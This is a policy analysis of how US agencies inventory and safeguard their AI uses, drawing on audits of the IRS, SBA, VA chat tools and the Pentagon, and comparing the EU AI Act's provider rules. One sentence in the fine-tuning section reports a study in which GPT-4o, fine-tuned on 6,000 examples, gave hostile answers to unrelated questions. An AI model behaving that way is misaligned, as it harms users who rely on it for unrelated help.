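Some of that 70 percent increase comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much and that it had started to include research and development projects. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51 percent. Part of that growth may also come from changes in reporting. The Department of Energy's total more than quadrupled to 340, and an earlier jump in its numbers came from a clarification of which research counts. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, analyzed the inventory. Asked whether new uses or better reporting caused the increase, she told FedScoop it was "probably both and also NASA."

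The total is also a poor measure of how much AI agencies use, because an entry can be anything from an abandoned experiment to a tool that thousands of people rely on. About 9 percent of the entries are for retired uses. Among entries that list a stage, nearly 60 percent are pilots or not yet running, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

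### Are the safeguards in place?

Agencies classified 445 of the 3,611 uses (12 percent) as high-impact, compared with 16 percent for the nearest equivalent categories in 2024. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445.

In April 2026, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. According to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, agencies had finished impact assessments for over 80 percent of their riskiest uses by December 2024. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the earlier one covers a single safeguard, while Brookings counted a use if any required information was missing. A blank field may also mean that an agency did the work but didn't record it. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, but OMB's deadline required agencies to document the safeguards as well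 as have them.

In January 2026, ICE, the Department of Homeland Security's immigration enforcement agency, was already using an app called Mobile Fortify in its operations but had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan, FedScoop reported. This was allowed until April. The department did not publish its updated AI inventory until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). By then it had filled in most of the missing safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses.

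Some of the department's other changes made the inventory less informative. ICE changed a license plate tool's status back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It gave no reason and deleted what it had written about the tool's safeguards. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity app for travelers as not high-impact, also without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had provided. ICE also revealed that a translation tool it uses in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

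There may be good explanations for all of this. The department at least revised its inventory partway through the year and retired some tools, including one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. But the reasons were often missing when the department decided that a system no longer needed safeguards, and those are the decisions that anyone trying to hold it to account would most want explained.

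Opinions on the DHS AI inventory differ partly because people judge it by different standards. GAO found in February that the January version contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. An inventory can have every required field filled in and still give the public very little information about whether a tool works.

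Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. The 2025 inventory has 110 uses that fall into a presumed category but that agencies decided were not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those previously in the riskier categories were now high-impact, while 32 had lost that status. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. (OMB's wording is "a principal basis", which is easier to meet.)

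Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. Her test is clearer, but it would also cover a lot of harmless software, since staff now use AI to summarize much of what they read. OMB wanted safeguards in proportion to the risk, but under its principal-basis test, the people who judge how much weight staff give to an output are often the ones who would have to do the extra work the safeguards require.

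The category may be getting narrower. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Human oversight, another of the minimum practices, takes staff time that some agencies no longer have. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

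### What the auditors found at the IRS

Agencies report the government-wide numbers themselves. GAO's March 2026 audit of the IRS is more revealing because the auditors compared the agency's internal AI inventory with documents and interviews. The IRS has used AI since at least 2008, and on paper each use has an owner, a business unit leader who is responsible for how the AI operates and what it achieves.

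In June 2025, the IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI, up from 10 in the first list in August 2022. Most were still in development. The IRS could leave 65 of the 126 out of its public inventory because they were sensitive or exempt research.

The IRS often added entries late. Forty-three uses had begun before that first list but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later, so a good part of the apparent growth came from the IRS discovering AI it already had. Another 27 appeared several months after work on them started, and 11 took at least a year or two. The IRS started work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for employees who might be insider threats, but did not list it until June 2025. Officials explained that the rules on what to include kept changing and that news of them took time to spread.

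GAO found at least one problem in 62 inventory entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no information on whether they were active or how far along they were. At least a tenth of the entries did not name all the business units involved. Missing unit names are particularly bad for accountability because the research and technology units often build tools for other parts of the IRS, so the inventory may not show who built a tool that goes wrong.

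One entry closely resembles what unit D did in the invented department. The IRS developed a tool to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now use it to choose returns likely to break the rules, and all three uses share one entry. IRS officials saw no need to separate them because the goal was similar. GAO disagreed because the units deal with different groups of taxpayers, and each use could have its own risks and its own high-impact status. GAO has the better argument, because repeatedly choosing the wrong people for enforcement would hurt taxpayers more than an unwanted research audit, and someone should check for that separately.

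Other tools were missing from the inventory altogether. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities partly with biometrics, used AI. The Criminal Investigation unit had several contracted AI tools that gather information online to help build criminal cases, and none was in the inventory. Officials responsible for missing tools knew that the IRS had a process for governing AI but did not know that it applied to AI from contractors. The criminal investigators also worried about revealing their methods, although a brief entry in an internal list would not have to reveal them. They later planned to submit seven more uses. The IRS has since started adding entries for ID.me and clarified its policy.

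About 80 percent of the listed uses involved a contractor, so other contracts may well contain AI that nobody has listed. As of May 2025, procurement officials had not searched existing contracts for it. They noted that a contract often describes the result the IRS wants without mentioning AI. This makes the AI harder to find, but the IRS already owned AI-assisted software that can search the full text of its contracts, and had listed that software in its AI inventory.

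GAO also found that no one at the IRS managed AI investments for the whole agency. In 2024, business units had to submit their AI uses for central review, but the reviewers did not check whether another unit already had a similar one. The IRS suspended the reviews in March 2025, when federal guidance changed, and left oversight to each unit. In February 2026, it brought back central review for parts of the process, but only for high-impact uses.

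One result was duplication. Five business units had at least six tools from different vendors for extracting data from paper tax forms. Two units had separate tools for analyzing the same form to find issues to audit, and staff said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool earlier. The Treasury Department's chief information officer chose a new tool to help modernize old code without asking the IRS's AI governance team whether the agency already had one. The IRS had two such tools, both of which have since been retired.

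For accountability, the units' lack of awareness of each other's work matters more than the duplication it caused. Units that don't know they have built the same thing can't warn each other when it fails. The AI governance team was the obvious group to connect them, but it had lost over three-quarters of its staff. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include searching existing contracts for AI and checking for overlap before starting work on a new tool.

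### A missing inventory at the Small Business Administration

The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order. Since 2021, it had been using machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans. In GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, officials said they had overlooked this tool because nobody had asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office. The agency compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024 but never published it. Officials could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

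In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that the agency's AI governance board had never met and that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was also missing from the agency's AI inventory. In January, the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for fraud prevention. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes fraud detection. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

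In Bovens's terms, GAO and the inspector general served as forums, and they got commitments to change. But at the SBA, they had no actor who could explain the decisions of 2024.

### Could an inventory answer "where do we use model M?"

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists the fields agencies may have to complete, including 23 general ones and nine on safeguards for high-impact uses already in operation. The general fields cover the name and purpose of the use, the office, the stage of development, the expected benefits, the outputs, the data behind the model, and whether the AI came from a vendor. They also include the vendor's name and the name of the authorized information system.

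There is no field for the model, its version or, when the vendor did not develop the model, the company that did. Agencies also do not have to record whether one use reuses a model from another. That omission is odd because OMB tells agencies in M-25-21 to share and reuse their models wherever they can.

The guidance also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, as long as they are not high-impact. These uses include drafting documents, summarizing reports, sorting email, writing code and searching agency information. If many offices use AI for the same purpose, the agency can report it once. OMB allows this because listing every use of off-the-shelf software would be impractical. However, OMB's deputy director for management said at an event covered by FedScoop that more than three-quarters of the major agencies have given at least one big chatbot to 10,000 or more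 employees. The AI that most federal employees use may therefore take up only a few lines of an agency's inventory.

Here is how the invented department would appear if it followed the federal rules.

| Unit | What the inventory would contain | Would a search for M find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A, chat tool for letters and summaries | A shared line for drafting and another for summarizing | Only if the agency adds the product's name and the name gives M away |
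| B, fine-tuned model for sorting complaints | Its own entry, probably as an in-house project | Only if somebody mentions M in a free-text field |
| C, contractor's product for checking applications | Its own entry, with the contractor's name | Only if the contractor has told C about M and C adds it |
| D, copy of B's model for choosing inspections | Its own entry, or a share of B's, as at the IRS | Probably not |

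A search could miss all four, even if every unit had followed the instructions.

After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software, which gave the government a reason to search for every use of it. Government Executive found 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude in the 2025 inventory, mostly from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. That count is a useful start, but it misses any use whose entry doesn't name Claude. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude through a contract with Palantir. A civilian agency with a similar arrangement could correctly list Palantir as the vendor and never mention Claude. Microsoft's Copilot, with 102 uses, is easier to find, but Copilot is a product, and Microsoft can change the model it runs on.

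According to Brookings, more than 1,600 entries give details of how the AI was developed. In the other 2,000 or so, a reader can't tell whether a contractor was involved, so those entries would not help with a search by vendor. Some agencies also don't keep the same identifying number for a use from year to year, so it can be hard to follow a system after someone renames it.

An official inside the agency could learn more by using the name of the authorized information system to find its security file, which may list the model or the cloud service behind it, but they would have to open the files one by one. Adding a field for the model to the inventory would take much less work, provided that vendors disclosed what was inside their products. The field would still go out of date, because agencies only have to update their inventories once a year and a supplier can replace a model in between.

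The inventory is no better at showing who answers for a system. Agencies must state whether they completed an impact assessment, but not who signed it. The only contact they must give is an email address, which they can replace with a general inbox in the public version.

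## Who notices when an approved tool is put to a new use?

Federal safeguards apply to particular uses of AI, so someone first has to declare each use. This works well enough for a tool built to do one thing. Making a license plate reader do something else takes a new contract or some engineering, which gives an official a reason to fill in a form. A chat tool requires neither, because people can put it to a new use by typing a different request.

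Suppose the department in the running example approves unit A's chat tool for drafting letters and summarizing documents. An employee asks it to summarize an inspection report, then to summarize five reports and say which restaurant sounds worst. Colleagues copy the prompt, and by spring they are using the tool to help decide which restaurants get a warning. Nobody bought anything, and the employee may honestly think of all this as summarizing. Monitoring the model for changes won't reveal the new use, because the model hasn't changed.

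### The chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician might paste in clinical information and ask the tool to draft a visit note. The clinician can then copy the draft into the patient's health record or use it to help decide on treatment.

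In October 2025, the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began reviewing how the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the department's hospitals and clinics, used these tools. It published a warning in January 2026, before finishing the review. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that VHA's work on AI depended on an informal collaboration between the department's chief AI officer and the National AI Institute, a three-person team inside VHA. VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The people who introduced the chat tools for clinical use had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, which helps oversee VHA's patient safety programs.

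The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The department had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools. The best evidence came from an app that two employees had built so that colleagues could share prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 that drafted notes and 17 that summarized a patient's care. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the sample shows what they used the tools for but not how often. Some outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff used the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that this figure isn't in the report, and infers that it comes from adding up the active users of two online discussion groups.

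The AI teams knew about the clinical use and encouraged it. They gave presentations on generative AI in health care, wrote tip sheets and hosted the site where staff shared their prompts. Everyone involved could see the new use, but nobody treated it as a separate use that needed its own assessment, and nobody tested the prompts centrally.

### Why a similar tool had safeguards

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note. The department labeled it high-impact, so the minimum safeguards applied. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported that the department was seeking a contract to expand the scribe's use. VA did not give the chat tools the same label, although most of the clinical prompts in the sample were for similar work.

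The department's AI leaders told VA OIG that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. One pointed out that neither tool was built for clinical work. The leaders had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one said the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW, a news site on government technology, that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make care decisions. Nextgov/FCW repeated this reply in *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*.

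The leaders had a point about federal policy, since OMB had told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy and let low-level officials accept risks. Nobody could test every possible use of a chat tool, and most uses, such as tidying up an email, don't need testing.

But VA OIG called the search engine comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool transforms its sources into new text. It added that the same OMB memorandum requires risk management in proportion to the expected risk. It cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination (fabrication) rate of 1.5 percent. Of those hallucinations, 44 percent were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also omitted 3.5 percent of clinically relevant sentences, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. The resulting rates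 are roughly 0.7 percent for major hallucinations and 0.6 percent for major omissions. VA's own rates could be higher or lower, since they depend partly on prompts that the department hadn't tested.

The argument that clinicians make the final decision is also hard to reconcile with VA's treatment of the scribe, which the department considered high-impact even though clinicians can correct its drafts. The difference is more likely because the scribe came with one obvious clinical purpose to put on a form, while the chat tools came with no particular purpose.

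The high-impact label belongs on the clinical use of a chat tool, whichever one the clinician opens, rather than on the tool itself. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence for their own report. They used structured prompts that colleagues had reviewed, checked the output against the original material, and judged that their use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. Graham (2026) reported on the practice in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. It's reasonable for the same product to need strict safeguards when it drafts medical notes and lighter ones when it sorts an auditor's interviews.

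VA's 2025 inventory lists 367 AI uses. Nextgov/FCW reported that the department classified none of them as uses that were presumed high-impact but found not to be. The inventory therefore contains no written reason for treating clinical notes from a chat tool differently from notes from the scribe.

### Why nobody would have seen a pattern of errors

VHA records medical errors and near misses in a system that it shares with the Defense Health Agency, part of the Department of Defense. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

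This is little comfort because the system had no category for AI. A safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient and never mention that a chatbot had drafted the note. VA also could not identify which existing records staff had written with AI, so it could not go back and check them. In 2025, the patient safety center had asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list of possible causes, but it had not received a formal decision. The center's AI lead had managed to get only one meeting about AI with the VHA office that houses the National AI Institute.

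Making each user responsible for their own output has the same weakness as unit-by-unit monitoring. A careful clinician who spots an invented symptom will delete it, and that patient is probably safe. But if the error comes from a prompt that hundreds of colleagues have copied, correcting one note does not protect their patients. Only someone who collects the corrections can see that they have a common cause, and at VA that person would most naturally have worked at the patient safety center.

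VA OIG recommended that the under secretary for health:

- define the permissible clinical uses of the chat tools and who oversees them;
- evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools like the scribe to the chat tools;
- build AI risks into existing patient safety programs and train staff to report them.

VHA agreed to all the recommendations, the first only in principle, and set a target of April 2027 for each. It had already given the patient safety center a seat on an AI subcommittee after the January warning, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. VHA also promised guidance on testing, monitoring and impact assessments for clinical uses, with penalties for staff who use the tools inappropriately.

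The penalties could make clinicians less willing to share their prompts openly, which is how VA OIG learned what they were doing. The plan has also lost some of its backers. According to Bureaucracy Times, VA's chief technology and AI officer announced his departure in March, and the under secretary who signed VHA's response resigned in July. Neither tool could search the web during the review, but VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

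### When a user becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act deals with new uses by changing who carries the legal duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. For high-risk systems, the provider has the heavier duties, such as assessing before release whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious risks.

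Article 25 moves the provider's duties to anyone else who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose tool, so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply the new one with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

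This seems a sensible way to divide responsibility. The maker of a chat tool cannot foresee everything customers will do with it, and a customer who turns it into a hiring tool should have to show it is fit for hiring. But it is hard to decide when the purpose has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two companies that license the same general-purpose assistant. One builds it into software that ranks job applicants, and clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The other gives the assistant to all its employees. Its human resources staff still rank applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarize résumés, and some start asking it to compare candidates systematically. It is unclear whether that company has become a provider.

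The second company is in much the same position as VA. Its management never decided to use AI for hiring, and each small step looks like office work. The Act's test for a substantial modification compares a system with the version its provider originally assessed, but a general-purpose assistant has no such assessment. If the threshold for what counts as a new purpose is low, thousands of ordinary employers could become providers because of what a few employees type. If it is high, a company could rely heavily on AI in hiring without anyone taking on the provider's duties.

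Schnurr warns against setting the threshold too low. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies with an interest in where the threshold is set, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the ambiguity it describes is real. Schnurr also finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was still preparing guidance on these rules in June 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, separate draft guidelines would extend the high-risk category to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

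### When does fine-tuning make a new provider?

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models. These providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could in principle become the provider of a new one.

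The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a high bar. The fine-tuning must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, based on the Act's threshold, and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models, based on a threshold the Commission set itself.

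Unit B would be nowhere near either figure. Suppose M has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and B trains it three times over on 5,000 complaints of 500 tokens (pieces of text) each. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 7,500,000 = 4.5 × 10¹⁸

This is about 740,000 times too small for the higher threshold and 7,400 times too small for the lower one. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at present. A company that does qualify has to cover only its own changes in the documentation, copyright policy and data summary, but it also takes on the additional safety duties if the original model had systemic risk.

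Computation is a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained new abilities, but a poor guide to whether its behavior has become worse. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples, which would also be far below the threshold, and it gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. In the Commission's defense, these duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and the Act deals with dangerous uses through its rules on high-risk systems. But an organization told that it is not a new provider could easily conclude that it has not changed anything important.

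The compute test also applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a model legally remains the same model when its original provider fine-tunes it. The developer of M could therefore change M's behavior far more than B did without legally creating a new model.

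### Which of these duties apply now?

As of December 2026, Articles 25 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates.

| Rules | When they apply |
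|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Articles 25 and 26, for listed high-risk uses such as hiring | From December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26, for AI in regulated products that counts as high-risk | From August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but according to its *General FAQ*, models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So the developer of M has legal duties today, while a company that quietly turns M into a hiring tool has another year before Article 25 makes it a provider. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to that company. The July 2026 amendments also softened a duty that could have helped staff recognize a new use. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's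 AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

### Unit D under both sets of rules

Since unit D's ranking of restaurant kitchens is probably high-impact under the US rules, D's manager would have to declare it, someone would have to accept its risk, and the department would have to test it on inspections. These steps all depend on D reporting the new use. OMB wants agencies to monitor for changes in how people use AI, but only for uses that are already high-impact. If the department decided that sorting complaints was not high-impact, nobody had to watch for new uses of B's model, and VA's chat tools had the same gap.

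In the EU, the ranking would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment and access to essential services, and restaurant inspections do not fit easily into any of them. If the ranking is not high-risk, Articles 25 and 26 would not apply to D even after 2027. The rules on fine-tuning wouldn't apply either, since D copied a model and did no training.

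Suppose D also uses its copy to sort applications from people who want to become inspectors. Hiring is on the EU's list, so the change of purpose would create a high-risk system with a new provider. But that provider would be the whole department, because the Act places its duties on a legal person, public authority, agency or other body, and a unit normally isn't any of these. The department built B's system for its own use, so it is probably already that system's provider, in which case Article 25 would transfer responsibility from the department to itself.

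If B and D were separate companies, D could demand the information and technical access it needed from B. Inside one department, there is no other party to enforce that duty, so D has no legal claim on B's training examples or on the time of the people who understand them. D has to ask B's manager or appeal to whoever is above them both. A deployer's duty to warn the provider about risks is also meaningless when both are the same organization. If D belonged to a legally separate agency, these duties might have some force, even if the two teams worked in the same building.

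Because the department is a single legal entity, a regulator or a rejected applicant doesn't have to work out whether B or D was at fault, and the department can't escape responsibility by blaming one of its own units. The Act also sets some requirements for how responsibility is assigned inside the organization. The provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and a deployer must assign people to oversee the system. The first official standard for applying the high-risk rules, published in October 2026, covers quality management. But these duties help only if the department realizes that it has a high-risk system.

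The US rules are better at identifying the right person within an agency, because they call for an official close to the program to accept the risk of each use. The EU rules are better at dividing duties between companies, such as the department and unit C's contractor. Neither set of rules would reveal D's copy unless somebody reported it. The analyst in B who sent D the model is the person outside D most likely to know about it, but neither OMB's memorandum nor the AI Act requires that analyst to tell anyone.

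## Who answers for AI models inside the Pentagon?

The Department of Defense has about three million military and civilian personnel. It doesn't have to publish an AI inventory, so outsiders learn about its AI mainly from auditors. A central office writes the department's AI policy, and units called components, such as the Army or the Defense Intelligence Agency, buy, build and run AI under it. In 2022, GAO asked the department to write down who is responsible for what when these organizations work on AI together. The department agreed, but the recommendation was still open in May 2026, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of a later GAO audit on the blog Bot Mutiny.

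### A central office for policy, components for the rest

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer runs the central office, and CDAO refers to both the officer and the office. According to GAO's October 2026 audit, the CDAO provides policy, guidance and services such as training, while the components carry out the policy and find the staff and resources to do it.

This division of labor comes from a 2022 plan for Responsible AI, the department's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The plan lists 64 tasks and assigns them to particular offices and components. One of the first was for components to appoint or hire their own Responsible AI leads. In the plan, the department argued that people adopt AI faster when they trust it, so good oversight would also speed up adoption.

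Under this arrangement, a component can answer for its own system and the CDAO can answer for the guidance. Responsibility for a fault that affects several components at once is harder to assign. The department relies on a council of officials to share such problems, but the council stopped meeting for more than half a year.

### From the Joint AI Center to the research office

In 2018, the department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer and told it to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the center to merge with three other offices, which handled analytics, data and digital services. The merged office, the CDAO, began work in February 2022 and reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it down a level, to report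 to the under secretary for research and engineering.

The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the office's realignment "an effective demotion". Feinberg said in his memo that the move would bring AI research closer to deployment and clarify who looks after and pays for the department's main AI platforms. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, thought it signaled to the military that AI wasn't a priority. But Andrew Mapes of the CDAO said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made the office more prominent and let it work much faster.

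Neither man is neutral, but a precedent supports Shanahan. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". Congress then required its director to report directly to the secretary. But Under Secretary Emil Michael had a reason for bringing such organizations together. He thought their responsibilities overlapped and nobody was sure who had authority.

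### What GAO asked for in 2022

In March 2022, GAO reported that the Defense Department had started an AI inventory but had left out classified activities and had no full plan for finishing it. Components were also collaborating on AI without final guidance on their roles. The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed six of them.

A closed recommendation does not always mean the problem is solved. GAO asked for a plan for the inventory, and closed that recommendation after the department gave OMB a high-level roadmap with milestones. The department may have done what GAO asked, but in 2026 it still could not give a complete count of its AI. GAO also recommended a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The department produced a roadmap, merged parts of the platform into another system and later stopped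 supporting it. GAO closed that recommendation because users and programs had adopted alternatives.

The recommendation on roles is the only one still open. The CDAO issued its own charter in November 2024 and planned a second directive to define what the components had to do. It had not published that directive by August 2025, when Feinberg moved the office and ordered an update of the nine-month-old charter, so the components' roles were still undefined.

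### What the inspector general found in 2024

The delay in issuing the charter was a main subject of the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024). The deputy secretary had wanted the charter by June 1, 2022, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed a shortage of staff to publish policy and the amount of coordination the charter needed across the department.

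Without a charter, the CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed about where one's responsibilities ended and the other's began, and both worried about overlap. A 2022 memo had made the CDAO responsible for the "digital infrastructure" that components need for AI, but the chief information officer was already responsible for information systems. The two offices understood "infrastructure" differently, especially for cloud systems that include AI. During the evaluation, they began to work together on a database of AI spending, and the chief information officer handed over two policies on data sharing.

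The inspectors also found more than 60 official documents that still named one of the four merged offices as their owner. The new draft policies would have absorbed or canceled only six. The rest could have led someone looking for the responsible office to the Joint AI Center, which the department had closed in 2022. These documents resemble the "orphaned decisions" that Bovens described, except that each still named an owner.

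The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it objected to the statement that the department might be missing out on the benefits of AI because the CDAO had no implementation plan. It suggested blaming the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead. The inspectors refused because they had no evidence for this. Their refusal was fair, since the four offices they list as interviewed are all at headquarters and none belongs to a military service. But their own finding that the CDAO's role was unclear to the rest of the department has the same limit, because it rests on documents and on what headquarters officials said. The CDAO's explanation may well be right too, though breaking down barriers to AI was part of its job.

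### What GAO found in 2026

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. They were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 367 uses in 2025. The two departments may count differently, but a difference of only 11 is hard to believe given the size of the US military.

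The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to discuss shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had problems during this time that collaboration could have helped solve. Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff struggled to coordinate its tasks from the 2022 plan, and that the Air Force found it hard to learn what other components were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council now meets again, but it has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

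The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring, so the 2025 move has already weakened oversight, whatever its effect on speed. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's two new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs.

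GAO also surveyed 10 components about one AI use each. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Seven of the 10 respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks, and four said none of its requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles. The components did better on formal structures, since nine had created or begun to create oversight bodies in their guidance. The Marine Corps said it couldn't get the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks. The Air Force said it had too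 little information about the data and workings of contractors' proprietary models.

The "don't know" answers from those three components suggest that responsibility for monitoring was at least hard to find, since the survey question was about a single system that each component could look into. Somebody else in those components may still have planned the monitoring.

GAO warns that the results cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Even if GAO had picked the 10 uses at random, a result of three out of 10 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The survey closed on August 14, 2025, the day Feinberg signed his memo, so the answers describe the department before the reorganization and before most of its workforce was given a chatbot.

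### The services built their own chat tools

In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the military's unclassified network. Leaders wanted staff to have an approved tool so that they would not put sensitive data into public ones. About 700,000 people across the department eventually used it. In April 2025, the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

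The Air Force never publicly disclosed which models NIPRGPT used, though they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The tool posed the same problem as unit C's contractor product, on a larger scale. Someone in another service could use NIPRGPT every day without knowing which company's model wrote the answers, and would have had to ask an Air Force laboratory about any change in those answers.

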